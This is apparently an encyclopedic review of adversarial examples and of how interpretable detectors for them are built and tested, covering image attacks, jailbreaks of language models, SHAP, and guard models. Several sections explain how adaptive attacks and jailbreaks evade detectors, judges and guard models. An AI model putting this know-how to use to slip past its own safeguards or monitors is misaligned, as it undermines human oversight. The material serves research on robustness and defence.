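# Interpretability of defences against adversarial examples

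## Adversarial inputs, detectors and how detectors are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, without changing the input's true label. A typical case is a photograph of a truck that a classifier labels as an airplane after faint noise is added. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace work on adversarial examples from spam messages that evaded filters in 2004, through image classifiers from 2013 onwards, to the large language models that now take up much of the field's effort.

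Some defences try to make the model withstand adversarial inputs. Others add a detector, a rule that scores each input for signs of attack and flags those with high scores. Detectors now protect deployed language models as well as image classifiers, and the people who rely on them often want to know why a detector flagged an input. Roughly, a defence is interpretable when a person can find that out. Researchers disagree about whether interpretable detectors catch fewer attacks than opaque ones, and whether interpreting a detector can help show that it is secure. Both disagreements depend on how researchers define attacks and measure detection.

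### The formal definition

Let f be a classifier, x a clean input and y its true label. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where D measures the distance between two inputs and ε is a small number, the perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define it in nearly this form and state the assumption behind it: a change no larger than ε does not alter the true class. Nobody relabels x′ by hand. The budget stands in for a human judgement that the picture still shows a truck, and this lets a computer count an attacker's successes.

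Some papers compare f(x′) with the model's prediction on x instead of with y. The choice matters when the model misclassifies x, because the unmodified image then meets the definition above at distance zero. Many researchers therefore require that the model classify x correctly. The distinction also matters for detectors, because a clean image that the classifier gets wrong is an ordinary error, not an attack.

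*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual distances between images. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A common budget is 8/255 under L∞, which allows every pixel to change by up to eight steps on the brightness scale of 0 to 255. None of these distances matches human perception exactly, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect any of them. They defend the small-budget problem on the grounds that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail the realistic versions too.

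*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that a weighted sum is enough to explain why such small changes can fool a model. Suppose a model adds up n input values with weights w. If an attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the sum therefore grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so an attacker can make 3,072 small changes that all raise the sum.

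### Three standard attacks

Most tests of image detectors use a few named attacks. These attacks all rely on the gradient of the model's loss, which describes how a measure of the model's error changes with each pixel.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store, it changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

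Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

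The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an input x that makes the model give a wrong answer. It minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where x′ is the changed input and ℓ falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer. It also searches for the value of c that gives the successful x′ closest to x. Another setting controls how confidently the model must give the wrong answer.

### Jailbreaks

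The best-known attack on a language model is the jailbreak, a prompt or image crafted to make the model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, states the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for which

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where G is a harmful goal and the judge decides whether the model's output corresponds to it. Nothing in this condition measures the distance from an innocent prompt.

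Rando and colleagues explain why attacks on language models aren't limited to small changes to the input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the classifier should change its answer, so an image attack is interesting only when the change is small. But a harmful answer from a language model is unwanted whatever the prompt looked like, so attackers can use role play, social engineering, very long inputs or strings of gibberish.

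In principle, an image detector has a definite set of attacks to catch, namely every input that lies within ε of a clean image and fools the classifier. Jailbreak prompts have no such boundary, so a detector's measured detection rate may apply only to the kinds of prompt in the test. Successful jailbreaks are also harder to count, because the judge is usually another language model, and many judges score any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. Rando and colleagues add that a defence whose output filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score while missing the same prompts that the judge misses.

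### Families of defence

Robust training trains the model on attacks so that it learns to answer them correctly. Input transformation methods filter or randomise the input before it reaches the model, to try to remove the perturbation. Detection methods leave the model unchanged and classify each input as an attack or not, so that the system can reject attacks. Certified methods prove that no change to a given input within a stated distance can alter the model's answer.

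Mądry and colleagues put robust training into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the allowed change δ that most raises the loss L. The outer part is training, which adjusts the model's parameters θ to keep that worst-case loss low. Against the strongest attacks tested, a network trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

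Certified methods give firmer guarantees over a narrower range. Carlini and colleagues point out that the proofs usually cover only a specific list of examples, so they guarantee nothing about other inputs, including those the system will meet in use. An attacker can also change an input by more than the certified distance. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes one attack that does this with changes people cannot see and makes the defence issue a false certificate.

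Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, observed that researchers had turned to detecting adversarial examples after failing to make models classify them correctly. Detecting an adversarial input looks easier than recovering its true label because a detector needs only a yes-or-no answer, as Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. A detector can also be added to a trained model without retraining it. Language models have a narrower choice of defences. Rando and colleagues list external classifiers, random preprocessing, adversarial training and a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal state, and they argue that none of these yields a system whose security anyone can formally quantify.

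### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020), for instance, the score runs from 0 to 1. Some detectors learn the score from labelled attacks, while others learn only what clean inputs look like and treat inputs that differ greatly from them as suspicious. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper note in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) that detectors of the second kind usually still need someone to choose a suitable threshold.

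The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither figure means much alone. When Carlini and Wagner tried two early detectors on CIFAR-10 in their 2017 paper, catching 70% of the attacks meant flagging 40% of the clean images. Flagging 40% of all images at random would have caught 40% of the attacks at the same cost. (Papers do not all label the rates alike. *GAT* (2019) treats clean inputs as the positives, so a false positive there is a missed attack.)

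Researchers often report the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random clean input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false-positive rate, and this difference matters most in use. For example, one detector might score half of all attacks above every clean input and be unable to tell the other half from clean inputs. Another might score half of all clean inputs below every attack and be unable to tell the remaining clean inputs from attacks. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean inputs, the first detector catches about half of the attacks and the second catches 2%.

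Attacks are also rare in most settings. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it will almost always flag the one attack, but it will also flag about 100 clean inputs, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. If one input in 50 were an attack, the original detector would do well enough, because two in three of its alarms would be real. Its AUROC is the same at both attack rates, because AUROC compares one attack with one clean input, regardless of how common attacks are.

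### Activations and linear probes

Many detectors use values computed inside the model, as well as or instead of the input. Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The results are the layer's activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In an image classifier, the final layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

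A linear probe is a linear classifier applied to these activations. To train one as a detector, researchers run the model on many inputs labelled as attack or clean, record the activations h at a chosen layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for attacks and low for clean inputs. The probe adds little computation because the model already computes h. But h depends on the input, so anyone who controls the input has some control over the probe's score.

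### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses attacks made without regard to the detector, although the attacker may know everything about the classifier, including its weights. The tester runs PGD or a similar attack against the classifier alone, keeps the images that fool it, mixes them with clean images and records how well the detector separates the two. *MEAD* (2022) makes this test harsher by attacking each image in many ways, still without trying to evade the detector, and counting the image as caught only if the detector flags every version that fooled the classifier.

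An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, to defeat both the detector and the model. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) states that the attack must make the classifier give a wrong label and the detector pass the input as benign. The attacker usually writes a loss function that reflects both aims and runs an ordinary gradient attack on it. If the detector reads activations, the attacker can pick a natural image of another class and alter the input until its activations resemble that image's. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found this effective against many detectors.

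Attackers vary in how much they know about the model and its defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sets out a scale from white-box, with full access to the model and its defences, to no-box, with neither knowledge nor direct access. Carlini and Wagner used three levels for detectors in 2017. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, so the test is static. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how it was trained, but lacks the trained detector itself. This attacker trains a substitute, attacks that, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

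Static and adaptive tests can give very different results. In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), an adaptive attack cut one detector's true positive rate to 1.7% at a false positive rate of 5%, so the detector flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones. Passing a static test is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, though failing one is serious because a better-informed attacker can always use the same attack. Carlini and colleagues call testing against an attacker unaware of the defence a bare minimum. They ask testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

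An adaptive attack is not necessarily a strong one. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of published defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, but many of these tests reused an attack built for an earlier defence. They argue that each defence needs an attack designed by hand, and that no automatic procedure is enough. Strong attacks are harder to design for language models, because text is discrete and gradients give much poorer guidance than they do for pixels. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human experts still found stronger jailbreaks than automated search did, so the result of an adaptive test on a jailbreak detector depends a good deal on who the testers were and how long they tried.

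## What it means for a detector or defence to be interpretable

The previous section called a defence interpretable, roughly, when a person can find out why it flagged an input. People who call a detector interpretable can mean any of four more specific things. The first is that a person can follow the detector's rule from input to score. The second is that the rule's inputs have names people understand, such as image sharpness or prompt length. The third is that someone can explain what set off a particular alarm. The fourth is that someone knows why the rule tracks attacks, and so has a reason beyond test results to expect attacks to score higher than clean inputs.

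A detector can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a rule might flag an image when activation 417 in layer 12 exceeds 3.2. Anyone can follow this rule, but the activation has no name, so its value doesn't show what in the image caused the alarm, and nobody knows why attacks should raise it. A large neural network that takes fifty named measurements has inputs people understand, but nobody can follow its calculations, methods for explaining its alarms may disagree, and the reason it separates attacks from clean inputs may be unknown.

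An analyst can also explain an alarm from an otherwise opaque detector. Suppose a deep detector reads raw pixels and flags a photograph. The analyst covers one part of the photograph after another and finds that the score drops below the threshold only when a small printed sticker is covered. The analyst can now explain this alarm well, although the detector's rule is unreadable, single pixels have no useful names, and nobody knows why the network learned to react to stickers.

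The designers of a detector can know why it works even if it is not interpretable in other ways. Suppose a camera attaches a cryptographic code to each photograph, and a detector flags any photograph whose code no longer matches, including those with harmless edits. Changing a pixel makes the code wrong, and nobody without the camera's secret key can compute a new one, so the designers know why the detector catches tampering. But no person could do the computation by hand in reasonable time, the numbers inside it don't correspond to named concepts, and a mismatch doesn't show which pixels changed.

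Knowing why a detector works probably matters most for security, because it bears on how the detector will handle attacks that nobody has tried yet. Suppose a researcher saved all the attacks in a test set in one file format and all the clean images in another. A one-line rule about compression marks would separate the two perfectly. People could read the rule, name its input and explain every alarm, but the rule would be useless outside the test.

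### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers often claimed interpretability without defining it, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by the three kinds of transparency Lipton described.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. This depends on the model's size as well as its type. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person can check one of a decision tree's predictions by following a single path from the root to a leaf, but has to take in every branch to know how the tree treats all inputs.

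Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. This rules out models with anonymous or highly engineered features. The weights must make sense as well as the inputs, and Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can seem more meaningful than they are. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

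Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no comparable proof for deep networks. Some later writers use the term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure a model uses to produce its output, and counts nearest-neighbour classifiers as transparent because that procedure is easy to state.

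*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. The rule about activation 417 is simulatable, but it isn't decomposable because its only input is an anonymous feature.

None of the three covers why a rule works. Lipton mentions a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. In the data, asthma patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. The rule "asthma lowers the risk" is easy to read and was correct for those patients, but if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that made the rule true. Deploying a detector can similarly make its rule false, because attackers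 change their behaviour in response.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a single alarm can be convincing and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when deciding whether someone is likely to reoffend. Similarly, an analyst who reads a plausible but false account of an alarm may dismiss a real attack.

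People can't measure faithfulness by rating explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

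Researchers test explanations in several ways that don't depend on human judgement. They can erase the parts of the input that an explanation rates as most important and check whether the decision changes. If the explanation is itself a model, such as a short list of rules, they can count how often it agrees with the model it explains. They can also check whether similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. Each test relies on an assumption that may be false. The erasure test, for instance, relies on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently to the decision.

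Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will ever pass such tests on every input, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of the input space. This suits detectors, but the target is demanding because a method that is faithful on ordinary inputs may fail on attacks, which are the inputs an analyst most needs to understand. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

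### Attribution and SHAP

Many explanations of single decisions are attributions, which assign each input feature a number for how much it contributed. Analysts use attributions to explain alarms, and some detectors take them as input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

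SHAP treats the features as the members of the group. Let v(S) be the average score over inputs that share the values of the features in S with the input under study. With only two features, the attribution for feature 1 is

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)].

The first bracket is the change in the expected score from learning feature 1 before feature 2, and the second is the change from learning it after. With more features, SHAP averages over all possible orders.

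For a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference. Suppose a detector's score is 2a + b, where a measures pixel noise and b measures unusual colours. On average a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, so the average score is 0.9. A flagged image has a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, so it scores 2.0. SHAP attributes 2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 1.0 to the noise and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to the colours. Adding these to the average score gives 2.0. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property and two others: missing features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that feature more effect.

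Non-linear models can produce odd results. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. Now treat this as a detector that flags scores of 1 or more, and suppose it flags an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the expected scores are v(∅) = 3/4, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 5/4 and v(1,2) = 1. The attributions are

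φ₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0

φ₂ = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.

Changing x₂ to 0 leaves the score at exactly 1, and the detector still flags the input, because x₁ fixes the score by itself. The attribution of x₁ is zero only because learning x₁ first raises the expected score by 1/4 and learning it second lowers the score by the same amount. An analyst who took these attributions at face value would wrongly conclude that only x₂ caused the detector to flag the input.

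*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such failures to the averages, which include regions of the feature space that have no bearing on the prediction (here, the inputs with x₁ = 0). *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can even get the largest score. These proofs use functions that researchers built to make SHAP fail, so they don't show how often it misleads people about trained detectors. The zero is arguably a correct answer to a question about average scores, but an analyst looking at an alarm usually wants to know which features were enough to cause it. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the averages with a function based on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction.

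### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for important decisions, people should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations. Examples include short lists of rules and scoring systems with a few whole-number points. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation matches what the model computes.

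Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that can't replace the model must therefore differ from it on some inputs, and users can't tell which ones. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten.

Even an explanation that agrees almost perfectly with a model's outputs may rely on different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race was a predictor, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Explanations may also leave out too much. In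 one case, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, looked almost the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Rudin adds that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data have meaningful features, a claim that a later section tests on detectors.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" should be verified like any other. For example, researchers had described attention mechanisms, which assign weights to parts of the input text, as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the model produces its output.

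Rudin's central argument also applies better to explanations of a whole model than to explanations of one decision. A correct explanation of one decision can be far shorter than the model. In a large decision tree, for example, the explanation is the path the input takes, and Rudin accepts that a large logical model can have small explanations. The analyst can read that path directly from the tree, but for a neural network, someone has to show that a short explanation is correct.

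Others concede that explanations are approximate and argue that they help anyway. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw saliency maps, and another in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that better decisions don't prove faithfulness applies to the radiology result, although Hatherley and colleagues could fairly answer that doctors need better decisions more than faithful explanations. The result is harder to apply to detectors because nobody was trying to deceive the radiologists. An attacker who can choose the input may be able to find one that produces a sensible-looking explanation and a wrong decision.

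*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations as a source of hypotheses for researchers to test. On this view, a developer might use an attribution to find a suspicious feature and then change that feature to see what happens. Rudin comes close to agreeing in the case of a neural network for reading X-rays. The network had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine, and Rudin writes that even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed this.

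Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give Rudin some mathematical support in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider all the functions a model might be, given its output on one input and what people already know about it, and call an explanation informative if it narrows these to a less complex set. By this definition, SHAP is informative when the model is known to be a shallow decision tree, but not when it could be any decision tree. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because two functions can have the same value and slope at one point and differ greatly elsewhere. A developer can therefore make explanations informative by establishing that the model is simple, or by showing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

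Attackers can also read an interpretable detector. Lipton notes that FICO, a US credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for its choice of model. He also notes that people raise their scores without becoming better able to repay, for instance by asking for higher credit limits. Rudin answers that people can game a transparent system mainly when it measures the wrong things, and that improving one's credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. For a detector, the equivalent would be a score that an attacker could lower only by giving up the attack. Designers need to know why the rule tracks attacks before they can claim this, and they may not know that even if the rule is short and its inputs have names.

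### Four hard cases

Compact detectors such as FeatureLens apply a small classifier to a few dozen named measurements. Suppose the classifier adds up the outputs of one hundred decision trees, each six levels deep. A person could check one score with 600 comparisons. But the trees have up to 6,400 leaves between them, so nobody could keep the trees' combined effect in mind, even though the inputs have names. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point about very large numbers of simple rules.

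An analyst can still explain single alarms from a tree ensemble with a version of SHAP introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). It replaced a method that could lower a feature's attribution when the model was changed to rely on that feature more. But it still uses averages of the kind that Létoffé and colleagues criticise. The reassuring result for shallow trees doesn't automatically apply to ensembles, because a hundred shallow trees added together are equivalent to one very deep tree.

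A linear probe computes its score with a simple formula, w·h + b, and the usual training methods for linear classifiers are algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense. But if the layer has 4,096 activations, a person would need 4,096 multiplications to compute one score, and none of the activations has an obvious meaning. SHAP can divide the score among them in a way that is faithful under its assumptions, but this explanation tells a person almost nothing because it doesn't show what the activations represent. Researchers may look at high-scoring prompts and name the probe's direction "deception" or "harmful intent", but that name is a hypothesis. The probe may instead respond to a topic or writing style that the attacks in its training data shared.

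**A nearest-neighbour detector that shows similar examples.** This detector compares an input with stored examples and flags it if most of the closest ones are attacks. Lipton classes showing similar examples as an after-the-fact explanation, because he has in mind a neural network that reaches its decision in some other way. In a nearest-neighbour detector, the examples decide the outcome, so showing them is a faithful explanation, but it leaves out why they were the closest. If the detector measures distance between activations, an analyst may see that two photographs both show dogs on grass and make the plausible but wrong assumption that this is why they matched, when the distance depended on faint noise.

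Some guard models, which are language models that decide whether to block a prompt or an answer, also write out their reasons. These are easier to read than any other kind of explanation. But Lipton warns, as do Jacovi and Goldberg, that models trained to write explanations learn to produce convincing text, with no guarantee that it describes how the decision came about. The reasons can affect the verdict only if the model writes them first, because it then reads them before deciding, and even then the verdict may depend on something they omit. The attacker's prompt influences both the reasons and the verdict, so a prompt that produces a wrong verdict may also produce a fluent justification for it.

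Plausible reasons can be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) tested language models' explanations with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which of them affect the output. On two datasets, explanations that another language model rated as more plausible also tended to be more faithful, though the paper cautions that the sample was small. Neither dataset consisted of attacks on guard models. A more direct check for a guard model is to remove the phrase it gives as its reason for blocking a prompt and see whether it still blocks the prompt.

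### Defences that raise no alarm

A robustly trained classifier gives a label but raises no alarm, so people may instead want to know why an attack failed to change the label. Some researchers look for an answer in the classifier's gradients.

Liu and colleagues show that the same gradient can serve as an explanation and as an attack. Near an image x₀, the score for class c is approximately

f_c(x) ≈ f_c(x₀) + w·(x − x₀),

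where w is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The pixels with the largest values in w are those that most affect the score, so a picture of w is a simple saliency map. Moving the image in the direction −w lowers the score fastest, and FGSM uses the signs of essentially the same numbers to choose its step.

The gradient of an ordinary image classifier often looks like noise when displayed as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) reported that the gradients of robust models are often meaningful to people, and Günther and colleagues cite similar later findings by Kaur and colleagues (2019) and Srinivas and colleagues (2023). They also cite Serrurier and colleagues (2023), who trained networks whose output can never change by more than the input does and argued that these networks are easier to explain. Günther and colleagues connect these results to their own theorem, since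 gradients become informative when a function has small slopes and little curvature. Their mathematics concerns tabular data, however, and they leave images to future work.

A readable gradient describes how the defended classifier behaves near one image. If the gradient follows the outline of a truck, small changes along that outline affect the score most. The gradient doesn't explain why robust training had this effect or show which attacks the classifier will withstand. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 still misclassified more than half of the images under attack, and a researcher could not have inferred that error rate from how readable its gradients looked.

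A certified defence can prove that a network's answer for an image is stable without explaining the answer in a way people can understand. The proof may rest on upper and lower bounds for every activation in the network, computed layer by layer. A computer can check millions of these bounds, and a person who trusts the computation knows that no change to the image within the stated distance will alter the answer. But the bounds don't explain why the network classified the image as, for example, a truck.

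Some certificates rest on a short argument. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 0.8, and this lead can't shrink by more than 2 for each unit of distance that the image moves. Then no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the label. That step is easy to follow, but the figure of 2 may come from a computation too long for anyone to follow. The argument shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

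Occasionally one statement is both a certificate and an explanation. In the two-feature example above, x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x₂. This explains the output and proves that no attacker can change it by altering x₂ alone. Létoffé and colleagues call a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction an abductive explanation. They also define a contrastive explanation, a smallest set of features that someone could change to get a different prediction, and point out that finding one amounts to finding an adversarial example. In this case the set contains only x₁, the feature an attacker would have to change.

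## Detectors built on a small set of named features

A compact detector relies on a few named measurements, so its designers have to guess in advance what marks an attack leaves. If they guess correctly, the detector needs no large neural network, and people can understand its inputs from the start. Researchers have tried such detectors on images since 2016, at first with a single measurement.

### Early detectors

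Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns of variation in a set of images and ranks them by how much of the variation each explains. In photographs, the first patterns are usually broad areas of light and dark, and the last are fine details that hardly differ between training images. Treating each image as a mixture of these patterns, they divided the amount of each pattern by its usual spread and found that attacked images had unusually large amounts of the last ones. The variance of those amounts was their detector's only feature. The detector's AUROC was 1.00 against FGSM on three datasets, and between 0.92 and 1.00 against an attack that takes many smaller steps.

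They also tried to evade their own detector by penalising attacks with unusual variance. This search found no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. But every FGSM image on MNIST had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average, which is an odd figure.

Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels along the border of MNIST digits, which are almost always black. The last 74 of the 784 components mostly describe those pixels, so they account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. The detector measured the last 85 components, including these 74. Dividing even a faint change by such a small spread gives an enormous number, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border pixels had changed. It missed attacks that left the late components alone. A reader could have understood the detector's rule and named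 its input without noticing that it depended on a quirk of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had themselves warned that "any narrow metric can be gamed" and suggested combining several detectors.

Feature squeezing, introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), measures how much simplifying an image changes the classifier's prediction. One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels a pixel can have, and another smooths the image by blending each pixel with others. According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), the two complement each other because reducing the levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few.

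The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives an attacked image of a truck a probability of 0.9 for "airplane" and 0.1 for "truck", and gives the squeezed copy 0.2 and 0.8. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. For a clean image of a truck, the probabilities might change by only 0.02 each, for a score of 0.04. Xu and colleagues tested eleven static attacks and detected 98% of attacked images on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with about 5% false positives.

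This detector has a simple rule and a plausible reason for working, but its score comes from the classifier's output, which nobody can fully explain. An analyst learns that the prediction was fragile, but not what in the image made it so. Xu and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later work, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* soon reported adversarial images that the classifier labelled the same way with and without squeezing.

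### The Fourier spectrum

Other detectors measure the image alone. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes in brightness, such as a darkening sky, and high-frequency waves describe changes from one pixel to the next. Ordinary photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas FGSM's changes form a pattern that looks almost random from one pixel to the next. A natural measurement is the share of an image's energy at high frequencies:

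R = Σ |F(u,v)|² over the high frequencies ÷ Σ |F(u,v)|² over all frequencies,

where F(u,v) is the coefficient of the wave with frequency u in one direction and v in the other. The designer chooses where the high frequencies begin.

To illustrate R, suppose each pixel in a row of four has brightness 100. The constant wave's coefficient is the sum of the brightnesses, 400. The fastest wave alternates between neighbouring pixels, so its coefficient is the first brightness minus the second plus the third minus the fourth, which is 0. The coefficients of the remaining waves are also 0, so R = 0.

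Suppose an attacker adds +2, −2, +2, −2 to the row, making it 102, 98, 102, 98. The sum is still 400, but the coefficient of the fastest wave is now 8, so R = 8² ÷ (400² + 8²), or about 0.0004. If the attacker adds +2 to every pixel instead, the sum rises to 408, but the coefficient of the fastest wave stays at 0 and R doesn't change. Both attacks have the same L∞ size, but only the first adds a high-frequency component.

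R also depends on the clean image. A row that crosses a picket fence might have values 100, 140, 100, 140. The sum is 480, the fastest wave has a coefficient of −80, and the high-frequency share R is about 0.027, nearly 70 times that of the attacked flat row of sky. Adding +2, −2, +2, −2 changes the fence row to 102, 138, 102, 138, and R falls to 0.022 because the attack happens to reduce the contrast between the slats and the gaps. A detector that flags high values of R would therefore flag the clean fence before either the attacked fence or the attacked sky.

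*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) uses a score that divides the energy of the differences between neighbouring pixels by the energy of the pixels themselves. On a photograph of peppers, with a budget of 16/255, FGSM raised the score to between four and five times its clean value, and PGD roughly doubled it. A smooth wave of the same maximum size changed the score by at most 1%. The score therefore responds to how quickly a change alternates across the image rather than to how large it is.

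Corbino concludes that one threshold would catch both attacks, but a single photograph isn't enough evidence for this. A workable threshold depends on how much the score varies among clean photographs, and a clean picture of gravel might well score higher than the attacked peppers. PGD also made the classifier more confident in its wrong answer than FGSM did, while raising the score less. Corbino acknowledges that an attacker who tried to lower the score could bring it close to its clean value, though the attack would then require a larger change to the photograph or succeed less often.

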